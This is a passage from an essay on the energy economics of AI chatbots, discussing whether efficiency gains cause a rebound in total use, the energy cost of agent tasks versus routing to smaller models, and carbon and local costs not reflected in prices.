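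For short chatbot questions, the available numbers suggest at most a rebound, in which increased use offsets part of the energy saved through efficiency. *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* reports that ChatGPT handled roughly 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and more than 2.6 billion a year later, 5.8 times as many. Google reported that the energy for its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold over almost the same period. If OpenAI had made the same gains on every message, the total energy for ChatGPT's messages would have fallen by more than four-fifths. Even if these efficiency gains caused all the growth in messages, the elasticity of use with respect to efficiency would be only about 0.5.

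This is a crude test because it combines data from two companies and treats the median prompt as typical of all prompts. It also probably overstates the effect of efficiency. Most people use ChatGPT for free, so cheaper answers don't lower their price, and many of the new messages came from people who had only recently heard of it. Efficiency affects free users indirectly, by letting the company afford higher limits, better models and longer answers.

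The paradox is more plausible for longer answers and stronger models. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that use can grow through more tokens per session, as reasoning models write longer responses. OpenAI's business figures suggest something similar. The price of a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 47% a quarter, or more than fourfold over the seven months of OpenAI's study. If business users had accepted April's quality, each could have made 1.4 times as many requests in November as in April for about a third of the money. Instead, they turned to larger models. Ferreira (2026), in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*, observes that costs can rise uncontrollably even as models become more efficient.

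Agents could cancel out the savings on simple questions. Twenty short answers a day take about 6.8 Wh at 0.34 Wh each. Even if a perfect router reduced that to zero, a single agent task using 150 Wh would offset 22 days of savings. Someone who started delegating one such task a week would use about three times as much energy as before the router, though the agent might be doing far more useful work.

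None of this proves that efficiency causes total use to rise. Total use could have grown anyway as the models improved, and without more efficient methods the same work would have taken more energy. To test for the paradox, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if it had stayed expensive. *Intelligence per Watt* raises the paradox as a concern, particularly if people leave agents running on their own computers all day, but doesn't quantify it.

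A shortage of chips makes it still less likely that routing will reduce total energy use soon. If a company has more work than its data centers can handle, it will use the chips freed from easy questions to train models or run agents. Routing then gets more useful work from about the same amount of electricity.

### Costs outside the price

Prices leave out some of the harm that electricity causes. Suppose a power grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and each tonne does $200 worth of damage. A 0.3 Wh answer then emits 0.12 grams and does about $0.000024 of damage. Including this damage would raise the cost of the answer's electricity by 40%, but the total would still be less than a hundredth of a cent. For 2.5 billion answers a day, the damage would be about $22 million a year.

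That is a small sum for a service of ChatGPT's size, and a carbon tax at this rate would rarely change which model should answer a question. The tax would matter more for agents, because a 150 Wh task would cause about 1.2 cents of damage, which could exceed the saving from using a smaller model on an easy question.

Averages also hide who is affected. Carbon emissions affect people all over the world, including many who never use a chatbot. People who live near a gas-fired power plant breathe its pollution. Other customers on the same grid may have to help pay for new power lines, depending on how regulators set their bills. A data center that draws scarce water or makes constant noise affects its neighbors. An average per question can't show these local effects, because they depend on where and when the company adds capacity.

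Users often don't see even the costs that companies pay. Someone with a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra to ask the strongest model for a taco recipe, at least until they reach a usage limit. Lighter users or investors cover the extra cost. Users' habits are therefore poor evidence that the best model is worth its cost for easy questions.

Running a small model at home doesn't necessarily reduce total energy use. *Intelligence per Watt* points out that local models move energy use from data centers to household grids. Adolf gives 2 Wh as an upper limit for an answer on a home computer, which is about six times OpenAI's average for a ChatGPT query. At that limit, the small model uses more energy, though at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour the answer costs the owner only $0.0004, which many people would gladly pay for the privacy.
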